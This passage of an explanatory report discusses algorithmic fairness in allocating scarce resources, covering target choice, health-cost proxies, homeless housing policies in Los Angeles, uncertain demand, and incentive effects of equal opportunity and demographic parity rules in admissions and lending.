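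The size of this gain depends on how the researchers set up the test. They assumed that before screening the lender knew only the base rate for non-owners as a group, and that screening revealed everything in the dataset about each of them. A real lender would usually know more at the start and might learn less from screening. The budget also had to balance only on average, so the lender would sometimes overspend.

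The same approach can satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity in Population Two. Suppose the college could screen group B's top scorers and learn that each has a true score of either 0.9 or 0.1, and that screening 20 people costs as much as one place. It could screen about 154 people and give about 96 places to each group, all to people with a score of 0.9. Both rules would be met, and about 173 of the entrants would be qualified. With no fairness rule, the college could admit at most 160 qualified people without screening and about 173 with it, so if it screens, following both rules would barely change the number of qualified entrants.

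This works only if screening that informative is available at that price. If screening cost as much as a place, the college would do better to skip it. It would then have to choose between 144 qualified entrants under equal opportunity, 150 under demographic parity, and 160 under a single threshold that admits nobody from group B.

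## Need, success or gain: choosing what counts as qualified

An institution can give qualified people in every group the same chance only after it has decided who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues warned that equal true positive rates mean little if the target variable is biased. Even with an unbiased target, an institution handing out a benefit has to choose whom to count as qualified, because the people who need the benefit most, those most likely to do well with it and those it would help most may be different people.

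### Three rankings of the same students

Suppose a college can tutor one of three students, and it knows each student's chance of graduating with and without tutoring.

| Student | Without tutoring | With tutoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| David | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Emma | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

Carla has the greatest need, Emma is the most likely to succeed, and David would gain the most. Choosing by need puts the worst-off person first. Choosing by success suits an institution that has to answer for its results, such as a lender that must be repaid. Choosing by gain produces the most extra graduates, but it passes over Carla, whose problems tutoring mostly can't solve.

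The target also affects how equal opportunity divides places between groups. Suppose the college has 100 city students and 100 rural students, and tutoring changes the outcome for 20 in each group.

| | City students | Rural students |
|---|---|---|
| Would graduate with or without tutoring | 60 | 20 |
| Would graduate only with tutoring | 20 | 20 |
| Would not graduate either way | 20 | 60 |

The college has 30 tutoring places. We assume it can tell which students are qualified under whichever target it picks, but knows nothing else about them. It holds a lottery among the qualified students, with the same chance of winning in both groups.

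| A qualified student is one who | Qualified city students | Qualified rural students | Places for city and rural students | Extra graduates expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| would fail without tutoring (need) | 40 | 80 | 10 and 20 | 10 |
| would graduate with tutoring (success) | 80 | 40 | 20 and 10 | 10 |
| would graduate only with tutoring (gain) | 20 | 20 | 15 and 15 | 30 |

Each policy satisfies equal opportunity for its own target, but rural students get two thirds of the places under one target and one third under another. When the college selects by gain, equal opportunity gives the same result as demographic parity. People who seem to disagree about equal opportunity and affirmative action may therefore be disagreeing about the target.

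### What an institution can observe

Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with a benefit and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The average gain for people with recorded characteristics x is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

*Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2020) points out that each person either gets the benefit or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes, with the benefit or without it, ever happens. This affects any measurement of a true positive rate, which requires counting the qualified people among both those who received the benefit and those who were refused.

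| Target | Qualified people among recipients | Qualified people among those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Observable | Not observable |
| Need | Not observable | Observable |
| Gain | Not observable | Not observable |

The table assumes that the institution tracks everyone's outcomes, but many institutions record them only for recipients. If the college that accepted 90 of its 120 qualified city applicants recorded outcomes only for the students it accepted, it would know of just those 90 qualified city applicants. Its measured true positive rate would therefore be 100% for city applicants and for every other group.

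Need is hard to measure because a college cannot tell whether a tutored student who graduates needed the tutoring. If it counts only students who fail as having needed help, more effective tutoring will make fewer of the tutored students seem to have needed it.

A randomized experiment can measure the average gain, but not how many people gained. Among the city students, it would show that tutoring raises the graduation rate from 60% to 80%. Tutoring could be helping 20 students in every hundred and harming none, or helping 40 and harming 20. Anywhere from 20 to 40 students in every hundred could therefore be qualified by gain, so the true positive rate remains uncertain even after a perfect experiment.

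Without an experiment, researchers have to compare recipients with similar people who did not get the benefit. He, Guo and colleagues assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, receiving the benefit is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. This assumption fails if, for example, caseworkers pick the people who seem most motivated and do not record why.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

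Institutions often replace a target they cannot observe with something they already record. American health systems run care-management programmes that give extra help to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so many systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients, often by predicting how much each patient's care will cost.

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such algorithm, which affected millions of patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on their care than on that of equally ill white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients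 among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a fairness check based on costs could have missed this problem. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black patients are equally ill, that 80 of the white patients and 50 of the Black patients have high costs, and that a programme accepts 60% of the high-cost patients in each group and no one else. The programme satisfies equal opportunity if being qualified means having high costs, but it accepts 48 white patients and only 30 Black patients, even though the two groups are equally ill.

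The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that the new target reduced one measure of bias by 86%, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports 84%.

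Researchers have since looked for ways to spot such problems in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests one tool, AEquity, on 1,024 patients (3% of the available data), with equal numbers from each race. The tool compares total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets, and the researchers conclude that a sample this small is enough to find the least biased one. However, a tool like this can only compare recorded outcomes. Chronic conditions are a better measure of need than costs, but patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

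*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which facts about patients a score should use in the same kind of programme when the score's target is a poor stand-in for need. More information isn't always better then. Living near a hospital, for instance, might predict higher costs because it makes care easier to get, so a score that used it would favour people who already have good access.

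### Preferring the groups that gain most

He, Guo and colleagues consider what an institution should do if it can estimate gains and one group gains more than another. They use a causal tree to sort people into clusters with similar estimated gains, then compare two kinds of policy. Under "equal treatment opportunity", everyone in a cluster has the same chance of treatment, regardless of group. This policy is closer to one standard for everyone than to Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity. Under "affirmative action", chances within a cluster may differ between groups, up to a set limit. In both cases, a computer finds the policy with the best average outcome, given a fixed number of treatments and a maximum gap between the groups' average outcomes.

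The first test used 6,000 simulated people. Treatment is worth x to someone in the first group and 1.4x to someone in the second, "protected" group, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without treatment, everyone's outcome is zero. With enough treatments for 80% of people, affirmative action greatly improved the average outcome when only a small gap in outcomes was allowed, but made almost no difference when a large gap was allowed.

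He, Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to favoring the protected group, but when the limit on the gap in average outcomes is strict, their formula implies that it comes from favoring the other group. If average outcomes must be exactly equal, a policy that gives both groups the same chances can't treat anyone, because any treatment would put the protected group ahead. If chances can differ freely, the best policy treats everyone in the other group and only about 47% of the protected group. The extra treatments go to the people who gain less from them, because that is the only way to keep average outcomes equal.

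Their school example shows the opposite. It covers about 2,000 American counties, grouped by whether their share of Black households is above or below the median. The outcome is average test scores, and the treatment is above-median school funding. The counties with more Black households tended to have lower scores and larger estimated gains from funding, so preferring them both raised the average score and narrowed the gap between the groups. When at most 40% of counties could receive higher funding, affirmative action could also narrow the gap further than equal treatment could. It directed more of the funding to counties in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas.

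The examples suggest that preferring the group that gains most reduces inequality if that group starts behind, and can increase it if the groups start equal. The school results are weak evidence about what funding would achieve, since well-funded counties may differ from others in ways missing from the data. County averages also cannot show which students within a county would benefit.

### Homeless services and the choice of baseline

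Measuring gain requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which group seems to be treated better. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) shows this for homeless services. American policy on these services combines two of the possible targets. It explicitly aims to serve the most vulnerable people, but evaluates services by how many of the people they serve become homeless again.

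Let u be a household's expected outcome from the service it receives, and let u_min and u_max be its expected outcomes from the worst and best services for that household. Mashiat and colleagues define

improvement = u − u_min

regret = u_max − u

A policy could be considered fair if groups have the same average improvement, or if they have the same average regret. A household's improvement and regret always add up to u_max − u_min, which is how much the choice of service matters to that household. If the choice matters more on average to one group than to the other, no policy can equalize both measures. Mashiat and colleagues also prove that, unless every possible policy favours the same group on improvement, some policy will favour one group on improvement and the other on regret.

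They found such a policy in the records of 3,375 households in one metropolitan area from 2007 to 2014. Each household had received one of three services:

- **Transitional housing:** up to 24 months of accommodation with intensive support.
- **Rapid rehousing:** six months in a rented home, with less support.
- **Emergency shelter:** a bed for a month or two.

The outcome was an earlier model's estimate of the probability that the household would not need homeless services again within two years. The choice of service changed this probability by an average of 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for those with children. Households without children had 1.3 points more improvement, so the assignments seemed to favour them. But they also had 1.6 points more regret, which suggests that the assignments favoured families. Both differences arise because the choice of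 service matters more for households without children. Comparisons between households with and without a disability, and between Black and white men, also reversed between the two measures.

Measuring gains as ratios instead of differences can also change the result. Raising one household's chance from 10% to 20% doubles it. Raising another's from 50% to 70% adds twice as many percentage points but multiplies the chance by only 1.4. In one of Mashiat and colleagues' simulations, switching from differences to ratios reversed which group a random assignment seemed to favour.

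In another simulation, two groups had the same average outcomes from each service, but individual outcomes varied more in one group. When the researchers maximized the total benefit, 65% of the more varied group got their best service, compared with 46% of the other group. The effect is similar to that of an information gap. Large gains are more common in the group with more extreme cases, so maximizing the total favors that group.

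### Housing by vulnerability or by gain

In 2024, Los Angeles County had more than 75,000 homeless people and about 28,600 permanent housing places, many of them already occupied. Caseworkers have long used a questionnaire that scores people's vulnerability from 0 to 17 to guide their decisions. People who score 8 or more get priority for permanent housing with support, those who score 4 to 7 are recommended for short-term rent subsidies, and the rest are eligible only for other services. This system selects people by need. Neither the score nor its cutoffs are based on data about which housing helps whom.

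*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) presents an alternative based on gain. For each person and type of housing, its policy estimates the chance of a good outcome and subtracts a penalty that reflects how scarce that housing is. The person joins the queue for the option with the highest result. If the penalty for supported housing were 20 points, a person whose chance would rise from 50% to 75% with that housing would join its queue, but a person whose chance would rise from 60% to 70% would not.

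The study used records of 63,764 people assessed between 2015 and 2019, with the first three years for learning the policy and the last two for testing it. A good outcome meant no recorded return to homelessness within two years.

| Policy | People with a good outcome |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| Actual assignments | 59.46% |
| Cutoffs on the vulnerability score | 59.80% |
| Estimated gain | 62.53% |
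| Estimated gain, with minority groups at least as likely as white people to get housing | 62.51% |
| The same method with full knowledge of the test data | 63.45% |

The new policy would help about 500 more people a year to leave homelessness. Requiring that minority groups be at least as likely as white people to get housing reduced the rate of good outcomes by only 0.02 percentage points. In Tang and colleagues' data, a policy based on gain did not neglect the most vulnerable people, because they also tended to gain the most. The researchers had been concerned that it might neglect vulnerable people who respond poorly to housing. Selecting people by need and selecting them by gain can therefore favor largely the same people, but this has to be checked for each benefit.

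These results depend on estimates of how people would have fared with housing they did not receive, because denying people housing in an experiment would be unethical. The records also miss anyone who became homeless again without contacting shelters or outreach workers. Even so, the Los Angeles case shows why allocation and outcomes need separate checks. A 2018 report by the county's homelessness authority found that racial groups received housing at equal rates, but Black people in supported housing returned to homelessness more often than others.

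### Equal chances when the number of candidates is unknown

Even an institution that has settled on a target may not know how many people in each group meet it. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, study an institution that repeatedly divides a fixed number of units, such as loans, adverts or police officers, between groups. They call the people it wants to reach candidates, and the number of candidates in each group varies from day to day. An allocation is fair if a candidate's chance of being reached is nearly the same in every group. That chance is

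chance in group i = E[candidates reached in group i / candidates in group i]

and an allocation is α-fair if no two groups' chances differ by more than α. This applies the idea of equal opportunity to whole groups, and places no limits on how the institution treats people who aren't candidates.

The definition's requirements depend on how well the institution can find candidates within a group. Elzayn and colleagues consider two extremes. In the random discovery model, units go to group members at random. In the precision discovery model, units go only to candidates until every candidate has one. Suppose there are 60 health visits to give out between two towns of 1,000 residents each, and 100 residents of one town and 50 of the other need a visit.

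| Discovery model | Fair division of visits | People in need who are reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 and 30 | 3 and 1.5 on average |
| Precision | 40 and 20 | 40 and 20 |

Fairness means dividing units among groups in proportion to population under random discovery, which is demographic parity, and roughly in proportion to need under precision discovery. Most institutions are somewhere in between, and Elzayn and colleagues note that the same institution may be good at finding candidates in one group and poor at it in another.

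Under random discovery, an institution with no fairness rule would reach the most candidates by sending every unit to the group with the highest share of them. With ten groups of equal size, exact fairness can cut the number reached to a tenth of that.

Under precision discovery, the difficulty is learning how many candidates there are. If the institution sends 30 units to a group and all 30 reach candidates, it learns only that there were at least 30. Elzayn and colleagues call this censored feedback. They prove that to guarantee near-exact fairness under any pattern of demand, an institution must send each group enough units for half its members, and must do so many times.

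The proof compares two patterns of demand. Suppose a group has 1,000 members. On four days out of five, fewer than 499 of them are candidates, with the same probabilities in both patterns. On the fifth day, there are 499 candidates in one pattern and 1,000 in the other. An institution that never sends 500 units cannot tell which pattern it faces, but a candidate's chance of being reached differs between them. If a group has more than twice as many members as the institution has units, the institution can't get the guarantee at all. The theorem covers only very small tolerances, less than 0.05 percentage points for a group of 1,000, so it doesn't show that rough fairness is equally hard to learn.

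Institutions can avoid these extreme allocations if they know the general form of demand. Elzayn and colleagues assume that the number of candidates follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. Its average determines the whole distribution, so ordinary days also provide information about rare busy ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the units equally between the groups.
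2. Record how many candidates the units reached in each group.
3. Find the average for each group that best explains all the records so far, counting a censored day as "at least this many".
4. Work out the α-fair allocation that would reach the most candidates if those averages were correct, and use it the next day.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the new allocation would give a group nothing, keep the previous one, because a group that gets no units provides no information.

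They prove that this greedy method converges to the best fair allocation.

In the full version of the paper, they test it on crimes reported in Philadelphia between 2006 and 2016. The units are police officers, the groups are 21 police districts, and each officer is assumed to discover one crime a day if there is one to find. The city averaged about 564 reported crimes a day, with 11 in one district they mention and 44 in another. Poisson distributions fitted the daily counts well.

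With 400 officers, the allocation that discovered the most crimes had a gap of no more than four percentage points between districts, so a police force that tolerated such a gap would discover just as many crimes. With 50 officers, the same was true of a ten-point tolerance. The second result is weaker because 50 officers can discover only about 9% of 564 crimes, and a ten-point tolerance would therefore allow the police to ignore some districts completely.

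With 500 officers and a tolerance of five points, the greedy method came close to the best fair allocation well before the end of its 2,000 simulated days. It learned to maximize the number of crimes discovered before it learned to allocate officers fairly. It underestimated crime in every district, but by similar proportions, so it still divided the officers well.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes policing contentious. It uses reported crimes, which may differ from the crimes people commit, and assumes that sending officers to a district does not change how much crime happens there. It also treats discovering offenders as the only goal, though Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that the police have other aims, such as preventing crime and maintaining good relations with residents.

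### How uncertain demand affects the price of fairness

In *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2019) assume that an institution knows how demand varies but must divide its resources before it knows the actual demand. Their example is a committee with two generators for two villages. In any week, there is a 40% chance that two houses in village A lose power and a 70% chance that three houses in village B do. Each generator supplies one house, and the committee can't move it after a storm.

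| Generators for A and B | Chance for a house that needs one in A | In B | Expected houses supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0% | 67% | 1.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 2 and 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Lottery: 80% chance of 1 and 1, 20% chance of 0 and 2 | 40% | 40% | 1.16 |

A lottery makes the chances equal, which no fixed division can do, and it supplies more houses than giving each village one generator. Donahue and Kleinberg prove more generally that if an institution must allocate whole units without a lottery, there is no limit to how many times as many people the most efficient allocation can serve as the best fair one. If the institution can use lotteries or divide the units, and tolerates a gap of α in chances, that ratio is at most 1/α. With a ten-point tolerance, the best fair allocation could still serve up to 90% fewer people than the most efficient one. If chances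 must be exactly equal, the ratio has no limit even with lotteries.

These are worst cases, and for some common patterns of demand, fairness does not reduce the number of people served. An institution serves the most people when the last unit it gives each group is equally likely to be used. If the groups' demand distributions have the same shape and differ only in scale, this gives each group the same multiple of its average demand, which also makes the chances equal. Exponential distributions meet this condition, as do Weibull distributions with the same shape parameter. For power-law distributions, where extreme demand is more common, fairness can reduce the number of people served, but only by a factor that stays below a fixed limit for a given number of groups.

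Donahue and Kleinberg also differ from Elzayn and colleagues in averaging a candidate's chance over people rather than over days. Suppose a clinic can see one patient a day, and one patient comes on Monday and nine on Tuesday. The chance of being seen is 100% on Monday and 11% on Tuesday, so the average over days is 56%. But only two of the ten patients are seen, so the average over people is 20%. The average over people better describes a typical patient's chance, because the average over days gives Monday's single patient as much weight as Tuesday's nine.

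Mettanant and Fakcharoenphol (2021), in *Fair Resource Allocation for Demands with Sharp Lower Tail Inequalities*, show that the simple rule of giving each group units in proportion to its average demand often works almost as well as an exact calculation. If demand in every group has at most a 1% chance of falling 5% or more below its average, candidates' chances differ by no more than about six percentage points, and the institution serves at least 94% of the people it could have served.

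Binomial, normal and Poisson demand all meet this condition if average demand is large enough. For binomial demand, the formula requires an average of about 3,700 candidates per group, far more than the number of daily crimes in a Philadelphia district. The rule can fail badly when demand is erratic. Suppose one town needs exactly one ambulance every day, while another needs 100 on one day in a hundred and none on the others. Both need one a day on average, so the rule would give each town one ambulance. Everyone in need in the first town would get an ambulance, but only 1% of those in need in the second would.

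## How applicants and institutions respond to each rule

A fairness rule can change how many people in each group are qualified, although this report has so far treated each group's base rate as fixed. It can do so by affecting whether people study, which depends partly on whether studying will get them a place, and how much institutions spend on telling applicants apart.

### Low expectations that confirm themselves

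*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models two groups that are identical at the start. Anyone can become qualified by investing their own effort or money, for example in studying. The investment needed varies between people, but its distribution is the same in both groups. The institution sees each person's group and a noisy signal of their qualification, such as a test result, but not whether they are actually qualified.

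Suppose a college place is worth $10,000 to every applicant, and that 90% of qualified applicants and 40% of unqualified ones pass an entrance test. If the college accepts everyone who passes, becoming qualified raises a person's chance of a place by 50 percentage points, which is worth $5,000. In general,

incentive to become qualified = value of a place × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

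Each group has 100 people. Becoming qualified costs 10 of them nothing, 30 of them up to $2,500, 40 of them between $2,500 and $5,000, and the other 20 more than $5,000. The college gains five units from a qualified entrant and loses four from an unqualified one, so it wants anyone whose chance of being qualified is above 4/9, or about 44%. A group can then settle into either of two states:

| | College accepts everyone who passes | College refuses everyone |
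|---|---|---|
| Incentive to become qualified | $5,000 | $0 |
| Qualified people | 80 | 10 |
| Chance that someone who passes is qualified | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that someone who fails is qualified | 40% | about 2% |

Both states are self-sustaining. In the second, only the ten people for whom studying is no burden are qualified. Nine of them pass the test, but so do 36 unqualified people, so the college has good reason to refuse even those who pass. Nobody else then has a reason to study, which keeps the college's low expectations accurate.

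If group A is in the first state and group B in the second, the college discriminates between groups that started out identical. Yet its scores are calibrated, and it applies a single threshold of 44% to everyone, as critics of group-specific thresholds recommend. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a discriminatory algorithm makes no mistakes about the group it discriminates against. That would happen here if nobody could become qualified for free, because everyone the college refused in group B would be unqualified. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that when several states are possible, an employer's hiring rule in one state may meet fairness goals that its rule in another violates.

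### How equal acceptance rates can lower the standard

Suppose the college must now accept the same share of each group. Its most profitable choice is to keep accepting the 80 people in group A who pass, so it needs 80 people from group B. Only 45 people in group B pass, so it also accepts 35 who failed. Studying now raises a group B member's chance of a place by 18 points, so more of them study. If costs are spread evenly within each range, the number of qualified people in group B rises from 10 to 32, then to 37 and 39, and settles at 40.

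| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 80 | 40 |
| People the college accepts | 80 who pass | 60 who pass and 20 of the 40 who fail |
| Chance of a place for a qualified person | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of a place for an unqualified person | 40% | 70% |
| Incentive to become qualified | $5,000 | $2,500 |

Group B faces a lower standard, so its members have less reason to study and fewer of them pass. The college then has to keep the standard low to accept enough of them. Coate and Loury call this cycle patronization. They prove that affirmative action can in this way lead employers to believe, correctly, that two groups that start with equal ability are not equally productive. Group B is still much better off than before, when it had 10 qualified people and no places.

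The theory also allows a better outcome, in which 80 people in each group are qualified and equal acceptance rates require no adjustment. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested both predictions in a laboratory experiment. They easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, but participants' behaviour diverged from what the theory predicts for the patronizing outcome. This gives reason to doubt that patronization is as likely as the good outcome, though a laboratory experiment can't show how real applicants respond over years. The theory also leaves out the effect of role models. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021) notes the argument that seeing more members of a minority in high positions may encourage the next generation to invest in skills.

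A temporary rule works better than a permanent one in this example. Once 40 people in group B are qualified, 60% of those who pass are qualified, which is above the college's threshold. If the rule ended then, the college would accept everyone who passed and nobody who failed. Group B would drop to 60 places at first, but its incentive would double and it would recover to 80. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, mention a similar proposal by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen to impose demographic parity on a temporary labour market to bring about equality in the permanent one.

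### Why equal true positive rates can equalize incentives

*Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu 2025) applies Coate and Loury's model to institutions that use machine learning. A regulator can check an algorithm's predictions, unlike a manager's beliefs about an applicant. In an earlier version of the paper (October 2023), the regulator uses these predictions to calculate each group's true positive rate. If the predictions are accurate, it doesn't need to find out whether refused applicants were qualified. Zhu proves that requiring the institution to equalize these rates leaves only non-discriminatory steady states, where both groups face the same standard and are equally qualified. Other steady states, including patronization, remain possible under equal acceptance rates.

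The proof depends on how qualified people do on the test:

1. Qualified people have the same chance of each test result in both groups. In the example, 90% of them pass, whether a group has 10 qualified members or 80.
2. The college gains most by accepting the people with the best results in each group. To accept the same share of qualified people from both, it must therefore set the same standard on the test.
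3. Unqualified people also do equally well in both groups, so the same standard gives equal false positive rates and equal incentives.
4. Costs are the same in both groups, so equal incentives make the same number of people qualified.

If a college must accept both groups at equal rates, it has to accept applicants with lower test results from the group with a smaller share of qualified people, because a smaller share of that group tests well. This pushes the group's admission standard below the level that would equalize incentives.

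If the college starts with 80 qualified people in group A and 10 in group B, equal opportunity leads it to accept everyone who passes. It gains 328 units from group A and loses 99 from group B. Group B's incentive rises to $5,000, and 80 of its members become qualified. The college would then make the same decisions without the rule.

A non-discriminatory state can still be bad. If group B were four times as large, the college would lose 396 units on that group by accepting everyone who passed, more than it would gain from group A. The college would therefore accept nobody, people in group A would stop studying, and both groups would end up with 10% qualified. Zhu requires a good rule to narrow the gap in acceptance rates immediately, but a rule can do this just by lowering the higher rate.

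A regulator also cannot always drop the rule once it has worked. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) points out that the non-discriminatory state is stable in Coate and Loury's model, but often unstable in a market where buyers judge sellers by their ratings. Discrimination could return in such a market after the rule is dropped.

### What Zhu's result assumes

The 2023 theorem needs several conditions:

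- Becoming qualified is a choice, and it has the same costs and rewards in both groups.
- The signal is equally informative about both groups.
- The institution's predictions are correct, and it may use group membership, which the law can limit.
- The institution maximizes its own gain and has no fixed number of places.

Zhu proves that small errors in the predictions do little damage. A large information gap does much more, as in Population Two, where the college knows less about group B and equal true positive rates no longer bring equal incentives. The table shows how much being qualified raises a person's chance of acceptance, in percentage points, under the most profitable policy each rule allows and before anyone has changed their behaviour.

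| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 92 − 28 = 64 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Demographic parity | 92 − 28 = 64 | 68 − 52 = 16 |
| Equal opportunity | 92 − 28 = 64 | 92 − 88 = 4 |
| Equalized odds | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 − 40 = 20 |

Equal opportunity gives group B's members almost no reason to become qualified here, because the college has to accept nearly everyone in the group to reach its qualified members. Demographic parity gives them a stronger incentive, which reverses Zhu's ranking of the two rules. Equalized odds equalizes the two groups' incentives, as in Zhu's model, but only by reducing group A's. The case for using equal opportunity to encourage people to become qualified is therefore strong only where the institution can judge both groups about equally well.

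### One shared score

The June 2025 version of Zhu's paper recommends a different rule. It allows the groups to differ from the outset. For example, qualified members of one group may do worse on the test, in which case equal true positive rates would no longer mean equal standards. The training data may also have biased labels or an unrepresentative sample. Under the new rule, which Zhu calls common identity, the institution predicts each person's chance of being qualified twice, once as a member of each group, and averages the two:

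shared score = w × prediction as a member of A + (1 − w) × prediction as a member of B

The weight w is the same for everyone. With w = 0.5 and the two groups in their original unequal states, anyone who passes the test scores 55% and anyone who fails scores about 21%. The college can choose the cutoff, but people with the same test result always get the same decision. Zhu proves that in Coate and Loury's model, only fair steady states remain under this rule, and that the rule still works to a significant extent when the groups differ or the data are flawed. The best weights depend on what is wrong with the data.

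Removing group membership from the data does not have the same effect. If an applicant's school almost reveals their group, a group-blind algorithm would score people who pass at nearly 90% if they come from group A's schools and only a little over 20% if they come from group B's. The shared score gives both 55%. Zhu's 2023 version proves that no rule using group-blind data can guarantee both that the gap narrows immediately and that the end state is non-discriminatory, because discriminatory and non-discriminatory states can produce identical records.

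Zhu cites several empirical studies of similar rules, which found that a shared score would probably raise the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate. Those studies assumed the applicants would not change, so the claim that people would respond by becoming equally qualified still rests on theory.

### When being accepted does harm

Coate and Loury assume that everyone benefits from being accepted. A borrower who defaults may not. Liu and colleagues examine how a lending policy changes a group's average credit score one round later. If Δ(x) is the expected change for a borrower with score x, then

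change in average score = sum over x of (share of the group with score x) × (chance of a loan at x) × Δ(x)

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score, defaulting subtracts 150, and being refused leaves the score unchanged. A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much from a default as it gains from a repaid loan lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so without a fairness rule it never lowers a group's average score. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever a bank requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need for a loan to raise their expected score.

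In a hypothetical group B of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70% chance, 30 have a 50% chance and 30 have a 20% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Share of group B that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (no fairness rule) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 44% | +10.5 |
| 70% | about +1 |
| 75% | −4.5 |
| 100% | about −31 |

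Liu and colleagues call the graph of these numbers an outcome curve. It rises to a peak and then falls, because each additional borrower is less likely to repay. A rule helps group B, compared with no rule, if it raises the acceptance rate to between 20% and 44%. Between 44% and about 71%, the average still rises, but by less than it would without a rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above about 71%, the average falls, which they call active harm.

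Group B's position on its curve under a given rule depends on group A. Suppose group A is so large that the bank won't change its lending policy for that group. The bank lends to 75% of group A, who each have a 95% chance of repaying, and refuses the rest, who each have a 40% chance. Demographic parity then requires the bank to lend to 75% of group B, and the group's average score falls by 4.5 points. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to about 69%, and the average rises by about 1 point. Equal opportunity avoids active harm here, but group B's average would have risen much more with no rule.

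Liu and colleagues prove several general results about when this happens:

- Either rule can beat having no rule if the disadvantaged group's share of the population lies in a suitable range. Either can also harm the group if the group is small and the bank accepts enough of the other group.
- If the groups' scores have the same distribution except that one group's are lower throughout, equal opportunity can avoid active harm that demographic parity causes. This requires that lending to everyone above the lower group's own average would not harm it. In other populations, demographic parity helps and equal opportunity harms.
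- Equal opportunity can give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than it would get without a rule. This happens when the group is very unequal, so that most of its good borrowers already stand out and have a better chance than good borrowers in the other group.
- If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little to begin with, and both rules are more likely to help.

The simulation uses the same 2003 American credit scores for black and white borrowers as Hardt and colleagues. When a default cost the bank four times what it gained from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as no rule. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan gained, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule lowered that average. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the 75-point gains and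 150-point losses are assumptions, and the study does not follow any borrowers over time. It also measures well-being by credit scores, although someone might reasonably accept a lower score to get a loan they needed.

If a bank can predict how loans affect borrowers, Liu and colleagues suggest that it directly raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of group B if it could afford to. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), which simulates lending over many rounds, a lender that cared most about profit did best with equal opportunity, while the policy that best closed the wealth gap equalized outcomes and earned less.

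### Whether institutions invest in better prediction

Hardt and colleagues argued that equal opportunity makes institutions bear the losses from poor prediction and so rewards them for improving it. Fu, Aseri and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*. In their model, a firm chooses how much effort to put into its algorithm, and for the same effort it always learns more about the "regular" group than about the "protected" one. They compare equal opportunity with equal treatment, which applies one threshold to everyone.

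In each group, qualified people's scores are spread evenly between a and 1, and unqualified people's between 0 and 1 − a. More effort raises a, which better separates qualified people's scores from unqualified people's. Suppose a is 0.4 in the regular group and 0.2 in the protected one, and the firm sets the lowest thresholds that exclude every unqualified person in the regular group.

| Rule | Qualified people accepted, regular group | Qualified people accepted, protected group | Unqualified people accepted, protected group |
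|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity, same effort | 67% | 67% | 42% |
| Equal opportunity, a quarter less effort | 43% | 43% | 25% |

If the firm puts the same effort into improving its predictions, equal opportunity helps the protected group. But the firm earns less from each improvement than it would under equal treatment. Better predictions let it lower its thresholds, and equal opportunity makes it lower the protected group's threshold further, so it accepts more unqualified people. Fu and colleagues prove that the firm therefore puts in less effort. Its predictions are then less accurate for everyone, and it raises its thresholds. In the example, cutting effort by more than a sixth leaves qualified people in both groups with a worse chance of being accepted than under equal treatment.

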